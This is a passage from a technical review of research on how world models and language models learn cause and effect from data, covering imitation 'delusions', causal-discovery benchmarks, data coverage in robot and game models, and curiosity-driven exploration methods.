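Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. The prediction in step 5 would be correct if the expert had pressed the button. The error is to treat a random choice as evidence about the coin.

Their correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. An expert's choice is a clue to the coin, just as a teacher's choice of balls was a clue for the child, so a watcher should include the factor p(a | c) when updating its belief. After acting itself, the model should leave that factor out:

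p(c | do(a), o) ∝ p(c) p(o | c, a)

Right after the model presses red, the probability that the coin picked red is still 0.5, and so is the probability that the door will open. If the door then opens, the model can infer that the coin picked red, because it is learning from the effect of the press.

A delusion can reinforce itself over many rounds. Ortega and colleagues consider five slot machines, where one pays out 75% of the time and the other four 25%. An expert who knows the good machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model trained on this expert samples machine 3 and loses. The loss is evidence against machine 3, since it is three times as likely if the machine is bad. But the expert plays machine 3 six times as often when it is good. If the model treats its own play as the expert's, the play outweighs the loss, and the probability that machine 3 is the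 good one rises from 0.20 to 0.33. If the model instead treats its play as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. In one run of 20 rounds, a model without this correction played the same bad machine 19 times and won only five rounds. Of the three runs of each kind that Ortega and colleagues print, two uncorrected runs settled on a bad machine, while all three corrected runs found the good one.

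Something similar may be part of why language models make false statements. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that does not know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings are the same in every game and five change at random. The expert knows all 15 settings, but the log of its games does not include them. A small model trained on these games learned to predict that the lock would open as soon as it had flipped the last switches. The researchers then had the model play, labelled each game by whether the lock had opened, and trained the model further on those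 games.

| Training | Gap between predicted and true chance of opening | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Expert's games, then its own | 0.18 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

The gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training the model on its own games made its predictions much more accurate but hardly improved its success, because the last five settings were still hidden. Nearly all of its skill came from the expert's games.

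This remedy depends on the game supplying the result. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text is simply added to its training data, further training will confirm its delusions.

Another remedy is what Ortega and colleagues call *counterfactual teaching*. The model acts, the environment responds, and an expert who can see the hidden fact then says what the right action would have been. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, but the history keeps the model's own action. The expert must be available throughout training. The method doesn't work with fixed recordings, because if the model presses green where the expert pressed red, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recorded round that starts with green can't replace it, because the coin may have landed differently. Ortega and colleagues regard learning from recordings alone as an open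 problem in the general case.

Many practical cases are easier. If the observations reveal the hidden fact, the agent cannot be deluded about it. If a hidden fact lasts for a while, the earlier part of a rollout may contain clues to it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses such clues to imitate experts who saw more than the log recorded.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

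These results might suggest that a model trained on text can never understand cause and effect. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) similarly argues that language models learn p(Y | X) from a fixed body of text, whereas an agent needs p(Y | do(X)). The paper acknowledges that a world model trained only on passive data may also learn spurious correlations.

But text contains many reports of experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a drug trial is still an experiment when someone only reads about it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) adds that scientific writing often explicitly states what happens when someone fixes a variable, and that a language model can learn from these statements without doing the experiment. In the button example, the reader has the log of someone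 who pressed the buttons at random.

Lampinen and colleagues asked whether passive training could also teach a system to run new experiments. In their main task, five variables influence one another through a network that changes in every episode. An expert sets each variable in turn to a high or low value and sees how the others change. It then receives a goal, such as making variable E as large as possible, and chooses the best action. The learner trained only to predict the expert's actions and did not act until the test.

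In the training data, variable D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The learner had to discover an effect it had never seen, and it earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched either of two simpler rules, choosing by correlation or repeating whichever earlier action had given the highest value. In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant. The learner experimented on only those five, even for combinations that had not appeared in training.

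This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because their expert with the buttons knows the coin from the start. Lampinen's expert instead starts each episode by experimenting, and the record shows everything it finds out before it pursues the goal. Its choices don't depend on any hidden fact, so a learner that repeats the experiments will have the same grounds for the final action.

The learner also has to be able to act at test time. It did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with observation in both training and testing. Variety in the training data also mattered. The learner handled new network structures less well when the data covered 428 structures instead of the original 1,277, and poorly when it covered 195.

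The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In each game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and choosing the object that was unique in one of these features earned a reward. Without being told which feature mattered, the model could change an object's feature and see whether choosing that object earned the reward. It read four example games in which only two of the features ever mattered, then played a game in which the third did. It could solve the new game only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. For each condition, the researchers had chosen the best of ten sets of examples. The model did worse if the expert in the examples stopped experimenting once it had found the answer.

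All these causal networks were small and free of loops, and few experiments were possible. Lampinen and colleagues say they are not claiming that passive learning is as good as active learning. They showed that a system that watches people find causes can learn how to find them itself.

### Tests of language models

A language model can say that smoking causes cancer without having worked this out. *CausaLab* (2026) calls this the "causal parrot" concern, and recent tests avoid it by using invented systems.

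In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language models from scratch on artificial worlds. In the test worlds, a hidden cause made two variables move in opposite directions, even though raising the first raised the second. For each question, the model received four records and had to predict what would happen if someone set the first variable.

| Records in the question | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
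|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 of 50 worlds | 14 | 29 |
| Half observations, half experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Observations alone can't settle the direction in such worlds, so the middle row is the important one. Those models had experimental evidence and still often followed the correlation. When Xun deleted the observations from the question, the same model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. It had learned to use the experiments, but the observations overrode them. A larger model with 0.93 billion parameters made fewer correct predictions overall and showed the same contrast in reversals. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about leading models.

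In other tests, the model has to gather the evidence itself. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, used a machine and four objects, two of which could switch it on. Under one rule either of the two was enough, and under the other both were needed. Players tested any combinations they liked, then named the two objects and the rule.

| Player | Both answers right, either object enough | Both answers right, both objects needed |
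|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5, the strongest of these models, did better than the average adult, although each model played only 24 games per rule. The models always chose their own tests, so we can't tell from this comparison whether choosing helped them. Choosing did help people. When both objects were needed, 69% of those who chose their tests identified the objects, compared with 45% of yoked watchers. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% succeeded.

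*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) had models reconstruct a causal network from observations and a limited number of experiments. It scored the network's arrows by F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that were right with the share of true arrows the model found. A conventional statistical algorithm scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Random networks scored 23.6%, so the benchmark's scale needs improvement, as Deb and colleagues acknowledge. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested.

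*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis, based on 13 models and 6,727 episodes. The model must find which variables affect an outcome *directly*. It can test this by holding the other variables fixed, as the bucket did in Sobel and Kushnir's light puzzle.

Given enough data from well-controlled experiments, one mid-range model found the right variables in 14 of 15 cases, but it did so in only 9 when the same amount of data came from experiments that did not hold the other variables fixed. When models had to design the experiments themselves, Liu and colleagues looked at the errors whose source they could identify and traced 94% to the design rather than to the reading of the results, or 85% when the effects were nonlinear. A budget 125 times as large raised the success rate from 17% to 78% in the linear version, mostly because the models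 tested more variables. Even with that budget, the models ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of episodes.

These worlds had no hidden variables, so a model could often have found the answer by watching. In 80% of the linear episodes with stored observations, the model already had enough data to identify the direct causes but did not do the necessary analysis. Basic statistical tools considerably improved the results for several families of models. When given a written five-step procedure, three models also ran controlled experiments, which they had never done unprompted, but they still scored below the stronger models.

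## Actions and situations missing from the data

Even a complete record of skilled behaviour can be poor training data for a world model, because experts avoid actions they expect to fail. And the more uniformly experts behave, the less a model needs to predict the result of an action from the action itself, rather than from the situation alone.

### How much the action can explain

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure this by comparing a model's prediction errors with and without the action:

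Î = E[ D(p(·|s, a) ‖ p̂(·|s)) − D(p(·|s, a) ‖ p̂(·|s, a)) ]

Here p gives the true probabilities of the next state and p̂ gives the model's. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each prediction is from the truth. The prediction without the action, p̂(·|s), is the average of the model's predictions over the actions the policy takes in that state. E is the average over the states and actions in a dataset. A model whose predictions don't depend on the action scores 0, because its two errors are equal.

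The theorem is that on data from a given policy, no model can score more than the conditional mutual information:

Î ≤ I(A; S′ | S)

I(A; S′ | S) is the average number of bits by which learning the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S′, for someone who already knows the current state S. It depends on the environment and the policy, but not on the model.

Take the drawer with the catch, and suppose that lifting the handle always opens it and a straight pull never does. The result then reveals the action, so the mutual information is simply the uncertainty about what the policy will do. If the policy lifts 99 times in 100, that is

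−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

A policy that takes each action half the time yields 1 bit, and one that always lifts yields 0. If the drawer were locked, every policy would yield 0, because neither action would make a difference.

To prove the theorem, write out the two divergences. The true probabilities cancel, which leaves

Î = E[ log p̂(s′|s, a) − log p̂(s′|s) ]

and I(A; S′ | S) is the same expression with p in place of p̂. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(s′|s, a) / p(s′|s) equals q(a|s, s′) / π(a|s), where π is the policy and q is the probability that the action was a, given the states before and after it. The model's ratio is q̂(a|s, s′) / π(a|s) in the same way. Subtracting one from the other removes π:

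I − Î = E[ log q(a|s, s′) − log q̂(a|s, s′) ]

This is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and q̂, so it cannot be negative. The less accurately a model could be used to infer which action led from one state to the next, the further it falls short of the bound.

The theorem limits scores only on that policy's own data, though Bateman and colleagues describe the bound as a ceiling on what any model trained on the data can express. Even a perfect model scores 0.08 on the 99-to-1 log and 1 on the balanced one. A model trained on the 99-to-1 log might still predict straight pulls correctly, since the log contains a few. But training only reduces a model's average error, and on this log, learning what the action does can reduce that error by at most 0.08 bits per attempt.

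With enough data, a model can learn the effects of actions that an expert rarely takes. Bateman and colleagues trained models on expert behaviour in Four Rooms, a simulated grid where an agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. After training on 150 episodes, the model predicted the result of the expert's usual action almost regardless of the command. After training on 300,000 such episodes, it responded to commands almost perfectly. The expert chose its actions with a little randomness, so a large enough dataset included the alternatives. More data would not have helped if the expert had never varied its actions.

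### Collecting what is missing

Waiting for rare actions to turn up is expensive on a real robot. Bateman and colleagues' algorithm, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), trains a policy to look for them. For each step it pays the reward

r = log q(a|s, s′) − log β(a|s) + log ρ(s) − log d(s)

where β is how often the data so far contain action a in state s, d is how often they contain state s at all, and ρ is how often the agent is likely to meet that state later. In the drawer log, the first two terms give a straight pull log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits and a lift only 0.01. A twitch of the gripper that has no visible effect earns nothing from them however rare it is, because the result doesn't reveal that it happened. The last two terms reward reaching states that are scarce in the data.

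The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It fits networks that estimate q, β and d to all the data so far.
2. It computes the reward for every recorded step.
3. It trains a collecting policy on these scored records, favouring high rewards but staying close to behaviour already in the data.
4. It runs that policy for 100 episodes and adds them to the data.

Staying close matters because the estimated reward is also high outside the arm's normal workspace, where there is nothing to push. Since ρ is usually unknown, Bateman and colleagues treated all states as equally likely.

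AIM was tested on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Five rounds of AIM added 500 episodes to 3,000 expert demonstrations. On rollouts from a weak imitation of the expert, the resulting video model predicted the tip of the arm (its end effector) as accurately as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes, about 85 times as much data.

A harder test with longer predictions shows where this equivalence holds. The figures below are the share of pixels on the arm tip or the block that the model coloured correctly. The new task is to push the block away from the target. "Recovery" data come from a program that alternates between the expert and a random walk.

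| Training episodes | Arm tip, usual task | Block, usual task | Arm tip, new task | Block, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert | 26.7% | 32.2% | 29.7% | 19.0% |
| 300,000 expert | 27.5% | 40.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 48.5% | 40.3% | 37.5% | 20.1% |
| 3,000 recovery | 31.5% | 42.2% | 39.6% | 27.6% |
| 3,000 recovery + 500 AIM | 51.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% | 26.4% |

On the usual task, a hundred times more expert data hardly improved results for the arm tip, while the 500 AIM episodes improved them greatly. But on the new task, AIM did little for the block, and the 300,000 expert episodes were clearly better. The recovery data deserve more attention than Bateman and colleagues give them. These 3,000 episodes included some random movement and needed no special reward, yet they did about as well as the 300,000 expert episodes, or better, in every column of the table.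 All the results come from simulation, and the researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so small differences may be chance.

The last row also shows that the data can help a learner other than the one they were meant for. AIM chose its 500 episodes to fill gaps in the expert demonstrations, yet the same episodes improved the model trained on recovery data.

A dataset can lack situations as well as actions. In Four Rooms, random actions produced the best data when each episode began in a random place, but much worse data when every episode began in the same place, because the agent seldom left the first room. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) isolates this effect with datasets of equal size. The researchers kept a world model fixed and trained an add-on to estimate the travelling distance between two places. A planner used these estimates to get from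 room to room. It succeeded every time when half of the 25,000 training states were near a doorway and failed every time when none were, although about half of the training pairs in both datasets were on opposite sides of the wall.

### Who acted, and how varied the actions were

The strongest evidence from a physical robot comes from *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a video model already trained on a large robot dataset and trained it further on six hours of either *human demonstrations*, *human play* or *robot play*. In the demonstrations, an operator steered the arm through set tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl or folding a towel. In human play, the operator did whatever they liked with the objects. In robot play, a vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, and a general-purpose robot policy attempted them, for up to eight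 hours at a time without supervision. The researchers wanted this policy to behave less predictably, and unusually worded tasks, such as "Slide the carrot near the beige container", had that effect.

They then gave each model the starting frames and actions of over 500 clips and compared the video it generated with what really happened. The error in the table is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look, so lower is better.

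| Type of contact | Human demonstrations, 6 h | Human play, 6 h | Robot play, 6 h | Robot play, 30 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

With six hours of data, the three models predicted successes about equally well but differed on failures, which demonstrations seldom contain. Training on robot play instead of demonstrations reduced the error by 18% on missed grasps and by 13–14% on slides, slips and collisions. The models trained on human data most often erred by showing a success that had not happened. Adding more demonstrations improved predictions little, while adding robot play still helped at 30 hours.

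Averaged over the six types of contact, about two-fifths of the improvement from human demonstrations to robot play appeared between the two human datasets, which had the same type of operator and differed only in the instructions. The other three-fifths came with the change from human to robot, but that also changed the behaviour, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that robots should learn from robots. When Yin and colleagues plotted the camera images by similarity, robot play covered a wider range than human play. The robot's movements were probably also more like those in the test, since about four-fifths of the test clips came from robot policies, and nearly a quarter came from the same family of policy that had collected the play data.

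The missing experiment is a yoked control, in which a person steers the arm through the same movements the robot made. The record would then contain the same states, actions and results, so a model trained on it should learn the same things. A world model's input doesn't include who chose the actions. Apart from hidden influences on the choice of actions, who chose them can affect what the model learns only through which actions were taken and in which situations.

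But variety alone did not make a video model accurate. Yin and colleagues also ran 18 robot policies inside each video model and compared the predicted success rates with real ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the model trained on robot play. The model trained on human play did worst, behind the one trained on demonstrations, and often produced blurry video. The researchers suspect that human play had the wrong kind of variety, because people playing with objects do things that no robot policy would do.

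### Board games and street maps

Games make it possible to check every prediction, because the rules determine each outcome exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. When trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% when trained on championship games. The researchers could also read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, with an error of 1.7% per square after training on random games and 9.4% after training on championship games.

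One plausible reason is that champions never make terrible moves, so their games don't show whether a move is illegal or just bad. But the random training set was also more than 100 times larger. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) compares sets of equal size, on the harder task of predicting two moves ahead. With 2,000 games each, the error rates were 78.5% for championship games and 76.3% for random ones. With 20,000 each, they were 34.7% and 70.8%. Random games had a large advantage only with the full datasets, where the rates were 28.1% and 5.2%. This suggests that much of the 2022 result was due to the amount of data. It doesn't show that championship games teach the rules better, because each model was tested on its own kind of game and expert games are more predictable.

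The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Li and colleagues looked only at the model's top choice. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) adds up the probability that such a model gives to illegal moves. This total rises as the game goes on but stays below about 7%.

In chess, too, training on random data did not always produce the better model. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, had programs play legal moves against language models to provoke an illegal reply. They compared a model trained on 500,000 random games with one trained on 500,000 high-quality games. An opponent that moved at random provoked an illegal reply in 95% of games against the model trained on random games and 82% against the model trained on high-quality games. When the opponent played the moves to which the model assigned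 the highest probability, the rates were 42% and 51%.

A chess model trained on 16 million expert human games looked sounder than it was. The strongest opponent tested, which looks for the move most likely to cause an error, beat it in just under 40% of games that began with openings from the training set, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The model had apparently learned to stay in familiar positions, where it seldom had to apply the rules to anything new. Training on random games did not produce a sound model either. A model trained on 10 million of them failed 97% of the time against the same opponent, even with openings from its own training data.

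The clearest case for varied training data comes from street maps. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and on random walks. Nearly all of each model's predicted turns were legal, but when the researchers forced detours, only the model trained on random walks still reliably produced valid routes to the destination.

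The researchers also drew the map implied by this model's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, and they concluded that even this model was far from having learned the city. Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found evidence against that conclusion inside the networks. They could nearly always identify the intersection the taxi had reached from the internal activity of the model trained on random walks, and they could edit that activity so that the model chose its next turn as if the taxi were somewhere else. The table combines the two papers.

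| Training routes | Number | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Next intersection read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 31 million | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The number of routes also differs, but that can't easily explain the pattern. Having ten times as many nearly optimal routes made almost no difference, whereas going from 31 million efficient routes to 91 million wandering ones made a large difference.

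Beckmann and colleagues traced the strange map to a different fault. The model had learned the streets, but its record of the taxi's position was sometimes wrong. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of the training data, even though that data came from random walks. Artificially strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position raised the share of test rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

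Beckmann and colleagues think the data is the most important influence on these models, but not the only one. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a method that also trains a network to predict its own next internal state. The method produced a more consistent map from the same random walks. In a small model trained this way, Beckmann and colleagues could read the next intersection correctly 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.9% with ordinary training.

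### Whether broad data waste effort

One objection to recording more of an agent's possible actions is that most of them are pointless, so the time would be wasted. A robot arm with six controls and ten settings for each has a million possible actions at every moment, nearly all of them useless. Random walks are also poor training data for driving directions. The model trained on them produces similarly wandering routes, while the one trained on shortest paths finds the true shortest path 97% of the time.

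The driving example is a reason to keep demonstrations for training the policy, but it doesn't show that the world model should train on the same data. The objection does apply to indiscriminate variety, as the poor results from human play suggest. In Push-T, Bateman and colleagues added 500 episodes each of random movement and several established exploration methods, and none improved predictions of the arm. They suggest that such data form "islands", far from the expert's behaviour and from each other, with nothing to help a model predict what happens in between. An agent learning a task spends much of its time in these in-between situations, making a poor attempt at what the expert does.

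The comparison was not entirely fair to the other methods, because some of them, including a curiosity reward for reaching states that a model predicts badly, had looked for new movements of the block, and their data improved predictions of the block. Whether data is wasted also depends on what the model is for. When Bateman and colleagues rewarded their collector only for reaching rare states, its data worked 16% better than the full method's for pushing the block away, a task that takes the arm far from the expert's usual path. For behaviour close to the expert's, human judges preferred the predictions of a model trained on data collected by rewarding only informative actions.

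Data that seems irrelevant can also help a model predict how unfamiliar objects will behave. Yin and colleagues tested their video model on fruit and blocks it had not been trained on. As they increased the variety of other objects in the training data, the prediction error fell by 29% for the fruit and 35% for the blocks, presumably because different objects slip and collide in similar ways.

For the same reason, a dataset doesn't need to include every situation. Li and colleagues removed a quarter of all possible Othello games, all those that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings, and the error rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.02%. The missing games followed the same rules as the rest, and many of their positions can also arise from other openings. The drawer is different because if everyone lifts the handle whenever they pull it, no amount of experience with lifting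 will reveal the catch.

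## How curious agents choose what to try

If nobody pulls the drawer straight, an agent can only find out what happens by trying it. But a robot has far more untried actions than it has time to try, and most would teach it nothing. It needs a way to estimate how much it would learn from an action before taking it. The AIM algorithm looks for actions that are rare in the data and have visible effects. Most curiosity methods instead look for gaps in the world model.

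### Two levers

*Expected information gain* is how far an agent can expect an action to shift its beliefs about the world's rules. Let w be a possible set of rules, p(w) the agent's current beliefs, a the action and o the outcome:

IG(a) = E[ D( p(w | a, o) ‖ p(w) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D here measures how far the beliefs move, and E averages over the outcomes that the agent considers possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure of an experiment's worth in 1956. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, use an equivalent form:

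IG(a) = H(o | a) − E[ H(o | a, w) ]

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the agent is about the outcome. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew the rules. The difference is the uncertainty that learning the rules can remove.

Suppose an agent has two levers, each of which lights a red or a green lamp. It knows that the left lever picks a colour at random on every pull. It also knows that the right lever always gives the same colour, but considers red and green equally likely. The outcome of pulling either lever is uncertain by 1 bit. The information gain is this uncertainty minus the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the lever's rule, which is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the left lever and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the right. The agent therefore pulls the right lever once, after which it has nothing more to learn from either lever.

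Computing information gain exactly is impractical for a large neural network, because it means averaging over every set of rules that the network could represent. Researchers use three main substitutes:

- *Prediction error* is the gap between what the model predicted and what happened.
- *Ensemble disagreement* is how much the predictions of several separately trained models differ.
- *Learning progress* is how much the prediction error falls after the model trains on new experience.

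For the table, suppose that five models predict green on the right lever with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The agent's prediction is their average, and one pull is enough to teach all five models the correct answer.

| Measure | Random lever | Fixed lever, first pull | Fixed lever, later pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Prediction error (squared) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
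| Ensemble disagreement (variance) | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 on average | 0.25 | 0 |

Suppose an agent that seeks prediction error can pull two levers, one with a fixed result and one with a random result. It has no preference at first. Once it has pulled the fixed lever, only the random one still produces errors, so the agent keeps pulling it forever. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an agent that stops exploring when it finds a screen showing white noise.

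The other measures avoid the trap only once the agent has learned that the left lever is random, which the example assumes. If the agent instead began by considering every probability of green equally likely, the first pull would be worth 0.28 bits. After ten evenly split pulls, the next would be worth 0.06 bits, and after a hundred, 0.007. An ensemble likewise needs enough pulls for all its members to learn that the probability of green is 0.5.

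An agent rewarded for learning progress can still get stuck on the random lever if it measures progress on the pull its model has just trained on. Suppose each pull moves the model's estimate a tenth of the way towards the colour it has just seen. After a green lamp, the predicted probability of green rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the squared error on that pull falls from 0.25 to 0.20. The next pull brings a similar fall whichever colour appears, so the agent keeps being rewarded. To avoid this, it needs to measure progress on pulls that the model did not just train on, or estimate how much error will always remain.

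Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, take the second approach. They train a separate network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain at each step however long the model trains, and reward the agent only for error above that level. The critic can learn this quickly because it only has to judge how predictable an outcome is, not what the outcome will be. In a simulated grid that mixed learnable and random events, their method produced a more accurate world model than methods that rewarded prediction error or visits to rarely visited places. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) also uses learning progress, and cites evidence that people monitor their own progress when they explore.

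### From surprise to Plan2Explore

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for prediction error, and in a second paper that year he proposed rewarding it for reducing that error instead. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues adapted the first idea to camera images by measuring the error in features that a network had learned, so that agents weren't rewarded for every unpredictable pixel. Agents were still vulnerable to noise, and two years later Pathak and others instead rewarded disagreement among an ensemble of predictive models.

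These methods usually calculated novelty after the agent had reached a place, by which time the place was no longer new. Sekar and colleagues' Plan2Explore uses the world model to look for novelty in advance:

1. The agent collects a few episodes at random.
2. It trains a world model that compresses each camera image into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change after an action.
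3. It trains five small networks to predict the code for the next image from the current state and action. They start from different random settings and see the data in different orders, so they disagree about anything unfamiliar.
4. It trains an exploring policy on imagined rollouts, with the variance of the five predictions as the reward.
5. It runs that policy in the real environment, adds the results to the data and returns to step 2.

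The exploring policy learns from data generated by the world model, but the world model learns only from real outcomes. If the model wrongly predicts something interesting behind a door, the agent may waste a trip, but what it observes there will correct the model.

The variance in step 4 is a proxy for information gain. Each of the five networks predicts an average outcome with a fixed amount of noise around it. The second term of the formula, the uncertainty that would remain if the rules were known, is therefore constant. The agent only has to maximise the first term, which grows as the five predictions move apart.

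After exploring, the agent receives a task in the form of a reward function. It works out which of its stored experiences would have earned a reward, then trains a task policy entirely in imagination. On 20 simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore did nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent that had received the task's reward all along. In the clearest comparison, which used a simulated cheetah, a world model trained on data from learning to run forward worked well for that task but was about as useful as one trained on random movement for running backward or flipping. Plan2Explore's model worked for all four cheetah tasks. Sekar and colleagues ran each experiment only three times.

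Plan2Explore scores each imagined step separately, and its five networks learn nothing during an imagined rollout. If it imagined pulling the fixed lever 15 times, it would count the 0.10 reward 15 times, although only the first pull would be informative. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from the information gain of a whole rollout, which splits into one term per step:

I(w; s₁, …, s_T) = Σₜ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

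Each term counts only what a step adds to the steps before it. The reward approximates this by subtracting the part of the ensemble's disagreement that earlier steps in the same rollout already explain. In one simulated building with many rooms, it led to roughly ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore's reward with the same ensemble. The gains were smaller elsewhere, and in one maze a method that seeks varied states had about twice as many successes as this reward did. Another experiment tested the noisy-TV problem by adding a random distraction that responded to the agent's actions. With this distraction in the grid mazes, methods without an ensemble almost never succeeded, while both ensemble methods still did.

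### Fifty trajectories from each collector

Success at tasks measures a world model only indirectly. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) also measured a world model's predictions, and compared curiosity with other ways of collecting data. Their dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects, navigating mazes and playing arcade games. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for testing. The model consists of a *tokenizer*, which compresses images into codes and turns codes back into images, and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next code from earlier codes and the action.

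Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They distinguish three kinds:

- *Perceptual* hallucination occurs before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, the tokenizer may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- *Action-marginalized* hallucination means that the model ignores the action and predicts an average future, as a model of the drawer does if everyone in its data lifts the handle.
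- *Scene-diverging* hallucination develops over a longer prediction, for example when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

They also found three warning signs that can be measured without knowing the right answer. The first is how far a predicted code moves when it is turned into an image and encoded again. The second is how much a prediction changes while the model refines it, and the third is how much it varies with different random noise. After adjustment for the amount of movement in the scene, each had a correlation of about −0.8 with rollout accuracy.

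Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a problem of coverage. Their evidence is that predictions improved when they drew training examples evenly from all tasks instead of letting the longest tasks dominate. But coverage has to mean more than the amount of footage, because the number of frames from a task predicted whether the model would hallucinate on that task hardly better than chance.

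They then collected 50 trajectories, or recorded episodes, per task with each of several collectors and trained the model further on each set. The curious collector imagined several trajectories, chose the one with the strongest first warning sign, and carried it out, replanning every 16 steps. The human players used a keyboard and had no set task. The table shows results on the ten new tasks. The prediction score is the gain in image quality, in decibels, over repeating the last image, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1.

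| Collector | Prediction, expert clips | Prediction, human-play clips | Prediction, both | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | −14.22 | −10.82 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | −0.09 | +1.41 | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +1.74 | +3.59 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | +2.64 | +3.04 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +2.20 | +5.58 | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| Curiosity | +2.66 | +3.35 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
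| All combined | +3.41 | +4.63 | +4.02 | 0.390 |

The model's planning score was 0.276 before it had any new data. Data collected through curiosity, which requires neither a skilled policy nor a person, raised the score by 0.049, while expert data and human play each raised it by 0.086. Curiosity's final score was therefore about 90% as high as the other two, but its gain was just over half of theirs.

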